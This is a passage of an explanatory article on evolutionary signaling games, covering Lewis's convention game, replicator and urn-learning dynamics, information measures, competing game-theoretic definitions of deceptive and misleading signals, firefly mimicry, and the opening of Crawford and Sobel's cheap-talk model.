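# Evolutionary signaling games and when misleading signals persist

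## Signaling games and how signals acquire meaning

A signaling game is a mathematical model of communication between two parties. The sender observes a fact about the world, called the state, and produces a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and then acts. What each party gains or loses depends on both the state and the act. The sender may be a monkey that has spotted a leopard, or an AI system that has a record of whether it finished a task. Biologists, economists and philosophers use these games to study how a signal with no built-in meaning comes to carry information, and whether it still does when the sender could gain by misinforming the receiver. A signal can mislead only a receiver who already responds to it, so the theory starts with the case in which the sender has no reason to mislead.

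### Lewis's game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the model in his 1969 book *Convention* to answer an objection from his former teacher W. V. Quine and others. They had argued that language cannot rest on convention, because people would have needed a language to agree on a convention. Lewis replied that a convention needs no such agreement and only has to be self-enforcing, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it while everyone else keeps to it (Pawlowitsch, 2006, *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*).

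In the smallest version of the game, a fair coin toss determines whether the world is in state 1 or state 2. The sender sees the state and sends signal A or signal B. The receiver sees the signal and performs act 1 or act 2. Both earn 1 if the act's number matches the state's, and 0 otherwise. They therefore have complete common interest, meaning that they rank the receiver's acts the same way in each state. The game is also cheap talk, because the choice of signal does not itself change what either of them earns. The rules do not tie either signal to a particular state.

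A strategy for the sender is a rule from states to signals, and a strategy for the receiver is a rule from signals to acts. Each side has four. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, work out the average payoff for every pairing, which is the same for both parties:

| | Receiver 1: A→act 1, B→act 2 | Receiver 2: A→act 2, B→act 1 | Receiver 3: always act 1 | Receiver 4: always act 2 |
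|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender 1: state 1→A, state 2→B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sender 2: state 1→B, state 2→A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sender 3: always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sender 4: always B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two pairings, Sender 1 with Receiver 1 and Sender 2 with Receiver 2, always earn a payoff of 1. Lewis called these signaling systems. In the system where A goes with state 1, if only the sender changes strategy, switching to the opposite code lowers the payoff from 1 to 0, and sending the same signal in both states lowers it to 0.5. The same holds for the receiver. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy, and the equilibrium is strict if any such change leaves that party worse off. Both signaling systems are strict equilibria. They also give the same payoff, so nothing about the signals favors one code over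 the other, and in this sense Lewis could call their meaning conventional.

The table also contains other equilibria. If the sender always sends A and the receiver always performs act 1, both earn 0.5, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The receiver gains nothing by responding to the signal, since it is the same in every state, and the sender gains nothing by varying a signal that the receiver ignores. Economists call this pooling because the sender uses one signal for every state. Pooling is a Nash equilibrium but not a strict one.

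Lewis assumed rational players who reason about one another's expectations and follow precedent. His account explains why a signaling system lasts once people have it. Pawlowitsch points out that the account gives no principled reason why players should end up in a signaling system instead of pooling, and that it doesn't answer Quine's hardest question, how the convention began.

### Selection in place of reasoning

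Brian Skyrms, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, took up that question without assuming that senders and receivers reason. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) describes how his version replaces Lewis's rational choice with natural selection or some simple kind of learning. Senders and receivers follow fixed rules, and the rules that lead to good results become more common. Because no one has to understand the game, the model can apply to organisms without much of a mental life. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) begins its list of natural signaling systems with bacteria.

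Biologists already had a test for whether selection can keep a population as it is. A population is evolutionarily stable if any rare mutant strategy does worse than the natives, either because it gets a lower payoff against them or because it ties against them and then gets a lower payoff than they do against other mutants. A signaling system meets this test because any deviation from it lowers the mutant's payoff. But if all senders send A and all receivers ignore the signal, a mutant that always sends B gets the same payoff as everyone else and selection does not remove it, so pooling is not evolutionarily stable. The economist Karl Wärneryd proved in 1993 that signaling systems are the only evolutionarily stable strategies in Lewis's game.

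It is tempting to infer that evolution will always produce them. But the test describes a population that has already arrived somewhere, and says little about where a mixed population will go. For that Skyrms and others use the replicator dynamics, the standard equation for selection in a large population:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (Wᵢ − W)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, Wᵢ is the average payoff to that strategy, and W is the average payoff in the whole population. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. The equation fits both genetic inheritance and a culture in which people imitate whoever is doing well.

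A numerical example shows how a code gets started. Suppose senders and receivers form two separate populations that meet at random. Among senders, 40% use Sender 1 from the table and 20% use each of the other three strategies. Among receivers, 50% use Receiver 1, 30% use Receiver 2, and 10% use each of the two that ignore the signal. Sender 1 then earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Sender 2, with the opposite code, earns 0.4, and the two pooling senders earn 0.5 each. The average over all senders is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.52, so Sender 1's share grows at the rate 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.52) = 0.032. If that rate holds for one unit of time, its share rises from 40% to 43.2%, while Sender 2 falls from 20% to 17.6% and each pooling strategy falls to 19.6%.

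By the same arithmetic, Receiver 1 grows from 50% to 54%. Sender 1 now meets more receivers who share its code, so its payoff rises from 0.6 to about 0.64 and it grows even faster. If Receiver 2 had started out more common than Receiver 1, senders using the opposite code would have had the advantage. Chance differences in the starting population therefore select one of two equally good codes, which Lewis's players could not do by reasoning alone.

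Huttegger and colleagues show that average payoff rises along every path of this system, which rules out endless cycling. They also show that with two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to a signaling system. Pooling cannot persist here because a few mutants who share a code will spread. Everyone in a pooling population earns 0.5, and the mutants also earn 0.5 against the rest of the population but 1 against each other.

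### Learning from urns

Selection needs a population and many generations. Two individuals who play the game repeatedly can reach the same result through a very crude form of learning, in which each does more often whatever has worked before. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues model this with urns in *Learning to signal*. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball for signal A and one for signal B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each urn starts with one ball for act 1 and one for act 2. On every round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act on it. Both put their balls back. If the act matched the state, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from. If it didn't, the urns stay as they were.

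Suppose the first round brings state 2, signal A and act 2, which is a success. The sender's urn for state 2 now holds two A balls and one B, and the receiver's urn for A holds two balls for act 2 and one for act 1. The next time state 2 comes up, the pair will succeed with probability 11/18, or about 61%, up from 50%. In state 1 their chance of success has dropped to about 42%, because the receiver is now more likely to choose the wrong act on hearing A. Averaged over the two states, their chance is 51.4%, slightly better than at the start. As the urns fill, each new ball changes the probabilities less, and behavior settles down.

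Argiento and colleagues proved that, with two equally likely states, the share of successful rounds in this process tends to 100% with probability 1, and the pair is equally likely to settle on either of the two codes. The proof had to show that the learners have zero chance of getting stuck in a pooling arrangement, which took some effort because there are infinitely many such arrangements.

### Measuring the information in a signal

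Payoffs show whether communication works. Skyrms uses information theory to measure how much a signal conveys. A signal carries information about the state if it changes the probability of at least one state. For each state, he takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, which gives a value in bits. He calls the list of these values, one for each state, the signal's informational content. Shea and colleagues prefer a simpler list of the new probabilities themselves.

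The quantity of information in the signal is the average of Skyrms's logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities:

I(signal) = Σ P(state | signal) × log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)]

When two states are equally likely, a signal that makes one of them certain doubles that state's probability and carries 1 bit of information. A signal that only raises the probability from 50% to 90% carries about 0.53 bits. A pooling sender sends the same signal in every state, so the signal changes no probabilities and carries no information.

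Averaging this quantity over all the signals, each weighted by how often it occurs, gives the mutual information between states and signals. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) instead measure the mutual information between states and acts, because a receiver may ignore an informative signal and they want to count only the information that the receiver uses. Acts can never carry more information about the state than signals do, since the receiver learns about the state only through the signals. With three equally likely states, the maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which a signaling system reaches.

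These measures don't show whether the information benefits anyone. When Sender 1 is paired with Receiver 2 in the table above, the act reveals the state perfectly, carrying a full bit of information, but the receiver always chooses the wrong act and both players earn nothing. Skyrms (2008) raises this case in *Signals* and answers that, when interests agree, a signal has transmitted its information successfully if the receiver acts as it would have if it had seen the state directly.

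### How signaling can fail when interests agree

In 1996 Skyrms wrote that "the emergence of meaning is a moral certainty". He withdrew the claim in a later book chapter, *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*. The good results for the emergence of meaning depend on there being only two states, and on those states being equally likely.

If state 1 occurs 90% of the time, receivers who always perform act 1 earn 0.9 on average while ignoring signals. Selection is then indifferent among senders, and half of them may always send A while the other half always send B. A few receivers who follow a code in this population would be responding to signals unrelated to the state, so they would perform the right act half the time and earn only 0.5. When the states were equally likely, receivers who ignored signals also earned 0.5, so those who followed a code were at no disadvantage and signaling could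 evolve. With unequal probabilities, some starting points still lead to a signaling system and others lead to pooling. Pooling becomes more likely as the probabilities become more unequal, but it also does less harm, because always guessing the more common state is right more often.

It is less clear how much this matters outside the model. The pooling populations form a continuous line, from nearly all senders on A to nearly all on B, and selection does not move a population along it, so small changes to the model can have large effects. A little random mutation collapses the line to a single point. According to calculations by Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger that Skyrms reports, this point is unstable, and signaling evolves from almost every start, as long as the probability of the more common state is below a threshold between 0.78 and 0.79. Above that threshold, pooling can survive,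 at least when senders and receivers mutate at the same low rate. If receivers experiment twice as often as senders, pooling is unstable whatever the probabilities of the states. High stakes also favor signaling, as when leopards are rare but a monkey that ignores the alarm loses far more than one point.

Costs can make pooling stable. In an example from Skyrms, state 1 has probability 1/3, one signal costs its sender 0.3, and paying attention costs the receiver 0.1. It is then a strict equilibrium for the sender always to send the free signal and the receiver always to perform act 2, so pooling is evolutionarily stable in the full sense and a small disturbance will not dislodge it.

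A different failure appears with three states, three signals and three acts, even when the states are equally likely. Suppose all senders use signal 1 in states 1 and 2, while in state 3 some use signal 2 and others use signal 3. All receivers respond to signals 2 and 3 with act 3, but some respond to signal 1 with act 1 and others with act 2. This is called partial pooling, because receivers can identify state 3 but can't tell states 1 and 2 apart. Everyone succeeds two times in three, and the signals carry about 0.92 bits of information out of a possible 1.58.

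State 3 has two signals and needs only one, so communication would improve if the other were used for state 2. But a mutant sender who uses signal 2 for state 2 gets the wrong act, act 3, from every native receiver. If native receivers respond to signal 1 with acts 1 and 2 equally often, this mutant succeeds only half the time, while natives succeed two thirds of the time. Mutants can invade only if the population has completely stopped using one of state 3's two signals, because they can then give it a new use without reducing their success.

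Huttegger and colleagues ran the replicator dynamics in discrete generations from random starting points. About 4.7% of the runs ended in partial pooling, and the rest reached a signaling system. Pawlowitsch and, separately, Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, derived the result mathematically, so the failures are not an artifact of slow computation. Partial pooling may still be fragile. When the simulations included mutation at a rate of 1% or 0.1%, every run reached a signaling system, apart from a few mutants in the population.

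Urn learning has the same weakness once there are more than two states. *Some dynamics of signaling games*, a review of these results by Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, describes a case with four states and four signals in which one state ends up with two signals while two other states share one. Learners have a positive probability of staying in this arrangement forever. The simulations in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* ended in pooling more often when the states were unequally likely, and less often when learners also removed balls after failures.

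In Lewis's game, sender and receiver earn the same payoff on every round, so the sender also loses when the receiver picks the wrong act. These failures of communication are therefore not deception. A partially pooling sender who sends signal 1 in state 2, and gets act 1 in return, gains nothing by being unclear. Both would do better under a signaling system, but neither can get there alone. A sender who misleads for gain, by contrast, profits from the receiver's mistake and would lose if the receiver could see the state. This can happen only if the two prefer different acts in at least some states. It also calls for a different remedy, because random experimentation can free a population from pooling when both sides benefit from the change, but it does not remove a sender's incentive to mislead.

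## Misleading, deceptive and merely vague signals

The traditional philosophical definition of deception requires someone to cause a false belief on purpose. It fits a human liar but excludes the many insects whose appearance has evolved to mislead predators, since an insect doesn't intend a bird to believe anything. It is also too strict for people. A bluff at poker can work without convincing the opponent that the player has a strong hand, as long as it creates enough doubt to make the opponent fold.

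In the published version of *Signals* (2010), Skyrms replaced both demanding parts of this definition, substituting probabilities that move in the wrong direction for false belief and a benefit to the sender for intention. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Peter J. Lewis (not the David Lewis who wrote *Convention*) explain why the benefit matters. A definition of deception has to exclude signals that mislead only by accident. If the sender benefits, selection or learning reinforces the signal, so its continued use is no accident.

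### Skyrms's three-state game

On Skyrms's definition, a signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It deceives if the sender misinforms systematically in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Skyrms measures benefit and harm against the payoff each would have received if the receiver had known the true state. The probabilities describe how often each state occurs when the sender uses the signal and need not be anyone's beliefs, so the definition also covers organisms for which, in Skyrms's words, "no plausible account of mental life is available".

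Skyrms's main example is a game with three equally likely states and partly conflicting interests. Each cell gives the sender's payoff first and the receiver's second:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fallis and Lewis illustrate these numbers with an imaginary species in which females are the senders and males, who choose where to mate, are the receivers. A female is terrestrial (state 1), amphibious (state 2) or purely aquatic (state 3). The pair can mate on dry land (act 1), in the water (act 2) or on the beach (act 3). Aquatic females can mate only in the water, so their interests match the males'. The other females do best on the beach, while a male does best on land with a terrestrial female and in the water with an amphibious one.

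If females gave no information, a male would do best by always choosing the water. He would average 6.67 and the females 4. If females revealed their type every time, he would always get 10, and they would average only 4.67. Skyrms looks at an equilibrium between these extremes, in which the female sends signal 1 in states 1 and 2 and signal 2 in state 3. After signal 1, states 1 and 2 are equally likely. Land and water would each give the male 5 on average, but the beach gives him 8 for certain, so he chooses the beach. After signal 2, he chooses the water. The female gets 10 in every state, the highest payoff in the table, so she has no reason to change. The male averages 8.67.

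When the female is amphibious, signal 1 raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2, so it misinforms by Skyrms's definition. She earns 10 and the male earns 8. If he had known her type, she would have earned 2 and he would have earned 10. The same reasoning applies when she is terrestrial. Skyrms calls the signal a half-truth and concludes that the sender manipulates the receiver.

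But signal 1 also raises the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 1/2, and the male does better with it than with no signal. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, objects that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth". The female knows exactly which type she is and signals only that she is one of two types, which is true.

### Accuracy instead of direction

Fallis and Lewis make the objection precise with a shell game. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets a spectator turn over the third cup. If it is empty, the spectator's probabilities change from 1/3 for each cup to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Nobody would call seeing the empty cup misleading, even though it raises the probability of the other empty cup. Signal 1 changes the male's probabilities in exactly the same way. With three or more states, anything that rules out a false state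 raises the probabilities of all the others, including the false ones.

As Shea and colleagues point out, misinformation in Skyrms's sense therefore also occurs in partial pooling between parties with identical interests, who have no reason to mislead each other. The definition also has stranger results. Suppose state 1 is true and some evidence changes the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). On Skyrms's definition this evidence misleads, because it makes the false state 2 more likely. Further evidence that restores the original probabilities also misleads, because it makes state 3 more likely. If the further evidence instead changes the probabilities to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), it still misleads for the same reason. But the two changes together make the true state more likely and both false states less likely, so the combined change does not mislead on the same definition.

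Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads if and only if it makes the probabilities as a whole less accurate. Two measures of inaccuracy are common. The logarithmic measure is −log₂ of the probability of the true state. Godfrey-Smith had already suggested using it to measure how far a signal's content is from the truth, so that a signal giving the true state a probability of 50% is one bit away. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each state's probability and its truth value, which is 1 for the true state and 0 for the others. In Skyrms's equilibrium, signal 1 reduces the logarithmic inaccuracy from 1.58 to 1 and the Brier score from 0.67 to 0.5, so the male ends up better informed on both measures.

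The measures can disagree. Suppose state 1 is true and its probability falls from 30% to 28%, while state 2 falls from 70% to 36% and state 3 rises from 0% to 36%. The logarithmic measure gets worse because the true state is now less probable, but the Brier score improves from 0.98 to 0.78 because the error is no longer concentrated on one false state. Researchers have not agreed on which measure is right, so the accuracy test leaves some cases undecided. But it settles Skyrms's case, because every measure that Fallis and Lewis consider gives the same answer there. The measures always agree when there are only two states, since any fall in the probability of the true state is an equal rise in the probability of the false one.

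Other equilibria of the same game contain misleading signals. In one, terrestrial females send signal 1 with probability 7/9 and signal 2 with probability 2/9, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females send signal 3. After signal 1, the male's probabilities for the three types are 7/9, 2/9 and 0. Land would give him an average payoff of 7.78, less than the 8 he can get on the beach, so he chooses the beach after signal 1 and, by symmetry, after signal 2. When an amphibious female sends signal 1, the probability he assigns to her true type drops from 1/3 to 2/9. The Brier score worsens from 0.67 to 1.21, and the logarithmic measure from 1.58 to 2.17.

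### What the sender gains

Fallis and Lewis count that last signal as deceptive, since it misleads the male and belongs to a strategy that earns the female 10 every time. But it is an odd case of deception, because an amphibious female earns 10 whichever of the two signals she sends, and would earn the same under the vague strategy, which misleads nobody. She gains from keeping the male unsure between two types, and tilting the odds toward the wrong type adds nothing. Fallis and Lewis reply that the strategy does at least as well as any other and much better than full disclosure, and that the game has many equilibria with misleading signals, so a population could easily arrive at one. This explains why selection would not remove the signal, but not why selection would favor it.

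A clearer case shows that Skyrms's measure of benefit is too generous. Fallis and Lewis describe a game with two equally likely states and three signals, in which the receiver answers each signal with the act of the same number. In state 2, the sender gets 4 from act 1, 0 from act 2 and 12 from act 3. The sender uses signal 1 twice as often in state 1 as in state 2, so when it occurs in state 2 it lowers the probability of the true state from 1/2 to 1/3. The sender gets 4, compared with 0 if the receiver had known the truth, and the receiver gets 0 instead of 10. This meets all of Skyrms's conditions for deception. But the sender could get 12 by using signal 3, which occurs equally often in both states and so carries no information about them. Given how often the sender uses each signal, the average payoff in state 2 is 4.5. Signal 1 earns less than that, so using it in state 2 is a mistake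 that the replicator dynamics make less frequent.

The measure can also be too strict. In another of their games, the sender has only two signals for three states. If the receiver knew that state 2 held, both would earn 10, but at first neither signal achieves this. In state 2, the signal shared with state 3 earns the sender 2 and the signal for state 1 earns 5, so selection favors the signal for state 1. When senders in state 2 use that signal 2/7 of the time, it lowers the probability of state 2 from 1/3 to 2/9. This misleading signal spreads because it earns the sender more than the other signal, but Skyrms's definition excludes it because the sender would earn even more if the receiver knew the truth. Both cases suggest comparing the signal's payoff with what the sender's other available signals would earn, since selection acts on this difference.

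Fallis and Lewis drop the requirement that the receiver lose from deception, because the receiver's loss does not explain why the signal persists and because people tell white lies for the listener's own good. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic deception*, defends a definition that requires the sender to exploit the receiver strategically but still allows altruistic deception in principle. Birch also objects that some definitions classify too much as altruistic deception because they count useful but ambiguous information as deceptive. Skyrms's three-state game raises the same problem, although the ambiguity in that game benefits the sender.

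### Content that depends on use

Even with better measures of accuracy and benefit, it can be unclear whether a signal is false. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum essay, describes a sender who says "dog" four times in five when there is a dog and one time in five when there is a tree. These probabilities are consistent with two meanings of the word. It might mean that there is an 80% chance of a dog, in which case it is always correct, or it might mean "dog", in which case the sender is lying one time in five.

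Shea and colleagues resolve this by identifying the states that keep the signal in use, which they call its functional content. They first calculate each party's baseline, its average payoff when the receiver does the best it can without signals. Then they find the states in which the receiver's response to the signal gives both parties more than their baselines. They weight each of these states by the smaller of the two gains multiplied by the state's probability given the signal, and rescale the weights to add up to one. A state in which only the sender gains gets no weight, because it gives the receiver no reason to keep responding to the signal.

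In the three-state game, the baselines are 4 for the female and 6.67 for the male. The male's response to signal 1 earns the female 10 and the male 8 in both states 1 and 2, so each state has a weight of 0.5. The functional content is "state 1 or state 2", which is true whenever she sends the signal. Shea and colleagues therefore call this strategic withholding of information. They reserve "deception" for a signal with false content that leads the receiver to act in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. For example, a low-quality male may attract a mate with a signal that benefits both parties only if the male is of high quality. If the receiver does not act as the signal would lead it to, the deception was only attempted.

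This definition gives signals functional content only at equilibrium, so it cannot classify a signal while behavior is still changing. Shea and colleagues also acknowledge that it fails in some games with costly signals. In these games, both parties can reach an equilibrium where they are worse off than they would be without signals, so no state beats both baselines and the signals have no functional content. Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* instead defines a signal's content as the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, rather than the information it actually carries. This definition also allows for false signals, because senders may depart from how they would use them at that equilibrium.

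Godfrey-Smith had earlier suggested applying the idea of stability directly to deception. A male vervet monkey may give a false leopard alarm to keep a rival away. Alarms given for real predators maintain the practice of responding to alarms, while false alarms would destroy it if they became common enough. Godfrey-Smith counts only uses that do not maintain the practice, like the false alarm, as deceptive. Skyrms's game has no such contrast, since using signal 1 in state 1 supports the male's response just as much as using it in state 2.

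To test this proposal, Fallis and Lewis imagine a sender using a signal more and more often in a given state. If the receiver would eventually do better by changing its response, the use is non-maintaining. They then return to the equilibrium with probabilities of 7/9 and 2/9. If amphibious females always sent signal 1, the beach would still be the male's best response to it, so this misleading use does not threaten the equilibrium. If they sent signal 2 more than 8/9 of the time, the male would become so confident of their type that he would switch to the water. This second use would undermine the equilibrium even though it moves his probabilities toward the truth. The first example is only as convincing as the claim that the misleading use is deceptive at all. The second is harder to answer, because it shows that too much honesty can also destroy an equilibrium. *Deception in Sender–Receiver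 Games* (2015), by the philosopher Manolo Martínez, adds games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining the transfer of information, although Fallis and Lewis dispute one of the examples.

Gregory McWhirter's *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016) instead compares a sender with the rest of the population. Receivers often know how senders behave on average but not how a particular one behaves. If most people say "I am innocent" only when they are, a guilty person can exploit the resulting trust by saying it too. A sender misuses a signal, in McWhirter's terms, when the true state is more likely given the signal from this sender than given the same signal from an average sender, and some false state is less likely. McWhirter defines deception as misuse that benefits the sender.

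This describes fraud well, but it makes deception depend on unusual behavior. If a whole population uses the same misleading strategy, no one departs from the average, so there is no misuse. The conditions can also hold when nobody is misled. Fallis and Lewis give the example of a signal that normally changes the receiver's probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). An unusual sender uses it in states 1 and 2 but never in state 3. When state 1 is true, this sender is misusing the signal, because the probability of state 1 given the signal from this sender is 1/2, not 2/5. But the signal still moves the receiver closer to the truth, since it raises the receiver's probability for state 1 from 1/3 to 2/5.

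### Deceptive signals in an even bargain

These definitions all classify signals one at a time. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues that what sender and receiver care about is the whole pattern of acts across states that their strategies jointly produce. The argument treats this pattern as a communication channel and borrows rate-distortion theory, which engineers use to work out how little information a channel can carry while keeping errors within a given limit. To turn payoffs into errors, Martínez rescales them separately for each party:

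distortion = (highest payoff − actual payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

A distortion of 0 is the best result and 1 is the worst. In Lewis's game with three equally likely states, guessing gives an average distortion of 2/3, and only a signaling system reduces it to 0. When interests differ, each channel has two distortions, one for the sender and one for the receiver. The problem is then to find the least information that keeps both within their limits.

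At Skyrms's equilibrium, the sender's distortion is 0 and the receiver's is 0.133. The same game has a mirror-image equilibrium that favors the receiver. The female sends signal 1 when she is terrestrial and signal 2 otherwise, and the male chooses land after signal 1 and water after signal 2. He always earns 10, so his distortion is 0. She earns only 2 in the first two states, so hers is 0.533. She can't do better by changing only her own strategy, because switching signals in either of those states would earn her 0. Acts carry 0.92 bits of information about states at both equilibria, so the amount of information can't be used to tell which party is doing better. Martínez argues that if the female manipulates the male at the first equilibrium, then the male manipulates the female at the second, by never choosing the beach.

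A compromise exactly halfway between the two equilibria would give the female an average of 7.33 and the male 9.33. They can reach it if she sends signal 1 with probability 0.3 and signal 3 with probability 0.7 in state 1, sends signal 2 with probability 0.7 and signal 3 with probability 0.3 in state 2, and always sends signal 2 in state 3. He performs the act with the same number as the signal. When she sends signal 3 in state 2, it lowers the probability of that state from 33% to 30%, and she earns 10 instead of the 2 she would earn if he knew the state. The signal is deceptive on Skyrms's definition and misleading by the accuracy measures. Martínez finds it awkward to accuse the sender of manipulation when the arrangement divides the gains so evenly.

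The example shows that a signal can be deceptive without giving the sender more than an equal share. But an arrangement that is fair on average can still mislead the receiver on a particular occasion. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, a forum post, accepts Martínez's mathematics but keeps the notion of a deceptive signal, on the grounds that signals suited to showing the receiver the relevant facts still differ from signals suited to controlling what the receiver does. The even compromise is not an equilibrium either. A terrestrial female earns 10 from signal 3 and only 2 from signal 1, so she does better by abandoning the agreed mixture. Martínez notes that no point between the two extremes is stable in this sense.

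### Femme fatale fireflies

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of other species, including *Photinus* species, and may eat the males that respond. *Firefly Femmes Fatales* (El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt, 2009) discusses this behavior, which James Lloyd had investigated, as a case of aggressive mimicry. Almost everyone first sees it as deceptive, so it is a good test of the definitions.

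An example with invented numbers shows where they differ. Suppose that a male passing a given spot has a 90% chance of finding no female there, an 8% chance of finding a mate and a 2% chance of finding a predator. When the mimicry is new, mates always flash and predators flash 1% of the time. A male that sees a flash then has a 99.75% chance of finding a mate and a 0.25% chance of finding a predator. If the female is a predator, the flash has misled him, because it lowered the probability of a predator from 2% to 0.25%. Since the flash brings the predator a meal, it is also deceptive by the accuracy test.

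Suppose the mimicry has become established and predators flash as reliably as mates do. A flash then means an 80% chance of a mate and a 20% chance of a predator. The probability of a predator rises from 2% to 20%, and both accuracy measures improve. As in the shell game, the flash rules out one possibility, an empty spot, and leaves the ratio of mates to predators at four to one. Fallis and Lewis accepted the consequence and concluded that established mimicry is sneaky but not deceptive. On Skyrms's definition it is deceptive, because the flash raises the probability of a mate from 8% to 80% when no mate is there, at the male's expense. That verdict matches ordinary judgment, but it relies on the same rule that makes the empty cup misleading.

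The definitions based on use reach the ordinary verdict differently. Males respond to flashes because some of the females are mates, so the functional content is "mate" and the predator's flash is false. Godfrey-Smith likewise separates uses that maintain the males' response from uses that would end it if they became more common. McWhirter's conditions also fit the predator, because her flashes always come from a predator while most flashes come from mates. They fit an honest mate too, because her flashes always come from a mate while not all flashes do. The two females differ in that only the predator gains from the male's ignorance.

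Fallis and Lewis later changed their minds. *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021) offers a new account of propositional content on which mimicry does mislead the receiver, even though the receiver learns the truth that it is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic. Artiga and Paternotte's *Deception as Mimicry* (2023) goes further and defines deception without signals. On its definition, a trait is deceptive if its function is to produce in the receiver the same representational state as the thing it copies, but with false content. Both a *Photuris* flash and a stick insect's resemblance to a branch meet this definition. It works whether the mimicry is new or old, but it attributes representational states to receivers, which Skyrms's framework was meant to avoid. The paper also leaves open how simple those states can be.

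### Can everyone deceive?

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork* that a maxim of lying whenever it is advantageous would defeat itself if everyone adopted it. Other philosophers had replied that universal deception involves no logical contradiction, and Skyrms made the stronger claim that it can be an equilibrium. Signal 2 in the three-state game is honest, so he modified the game to make every signal rule out some false states and raise the probability of others. With four equally likely states, for example, a sender might use one signal for states 1 and 2 and another for states 3 and 4. Each signal would raise the probability of one false state from 1/4 to 1/2.

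Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, objects that these signals only leave the receiver less well informed than she could have been. They do not mislead her, so Kant would not have called them deceptive. Fallis adds that Skyrms is right under a broader definition of deception, defended by Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, which includes preventing someone from learning the truth. The disagreement about Kant is therefore largely about whether withholding information counts as deception.

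If deceiving requires misleading, a short calculation supports Kant by showing that no signal can mislead in every state in which it occurs. In the formula for a signal's quantity of information, the logarithm for each state is also the improvement in logarithmic accuracy when that state is true. The weighted average of these logarithms cannot be negative, so a signal that makes the probabilities less accurate in one state must make them more accurate in another. In the equilibrium with probabilities of 7/9 and 2/9, signal 1 reduces the male's accuracy by 0.58 bits when the female is amphibious and increases it by 1.22 bits when she is terrestrial. The terrestrial case is also more common, and his average gain is 0.82 bits. The result assumes that the receiver's probabilities match the sender's current behavior. If senders have just changed their behavior, every signal may mislead for a while.

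The maxim Kant considered was to lie whenever it is advantageous, not to lie all the time. The calculation does not rule out a population in which everyone would lie if it paid, but honesty pays often enough that receivers keep listening. Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* finds that both lying and deception can occur in equilibrium. Sobel defines the two separately because a lie depends on the accepted meaning of a message, while deception depends on how the audience interprets it. This means that a literally true statement can deceive, and that a lie does not deceive if nobody believes it.

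### Withholding, misleading and deceiving

The accuracy test gives a workable way to separate vague signals from deceptive ones. A sender withholds information when its signal leaves the receiver no worse informed than before, but less well informed than the sender could have left it. The female in Skyrms's game does this when she sends signal 1. A signal misleads when it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate in the state where the sender uses it. A sender can mislead by mistake, like the one that earned 4 from a misleading signal but could have earned 12 from an uninformative one. A misleading signal is deceptive only if it stays in use because it benefits the sender.

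Established mimicry is the hardest case to classify. Under the accuracy test, the predatory firefly is withholding whether she is a mate or a predator, but under the test of functional content she is sending a false signal. The tests conflict because her flash also rules out a third possibility, that no female is there. In a game with only two states they usually agree, since a signal that rules out the false state also reveals the true one.

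## How much information survives a conflict of interest

In Skyrms's three-state game, the sender profits by blurring two states together. Much earlier, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel had worked out how the amount of blurring depends on the size of the disagreement. Their *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) studies cheap talk in which the state is a point on a line and the sender always wants a somewhat higher act than the receiver does. A department is in roughly this position when it knows what a project needs and reports to a finance office that sets the budget.

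### Exaggeration and intervals

In the standard example, the state x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses a number y, and the payoffs are:

receiver: −(y − x)²

sender: −(y − x − b)²

The receiver wants the act to equal the state, and the sender wants it to exceed the state by a fixed amount b, the sender's bias. Losses grow with the square of the miss, so a large miss is much worse than a small one.

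Suppose b is 0.05, so the sender wants an act 0.05 above the state. Exact reporting is then not an equilibrium. If the receiver believed every report, a sender in state 0.50 would report 0.55 and get the act it wants. If the receiver anticipated this and subtracted 0.05 from every report, the sender would do better by adding another 0.05.

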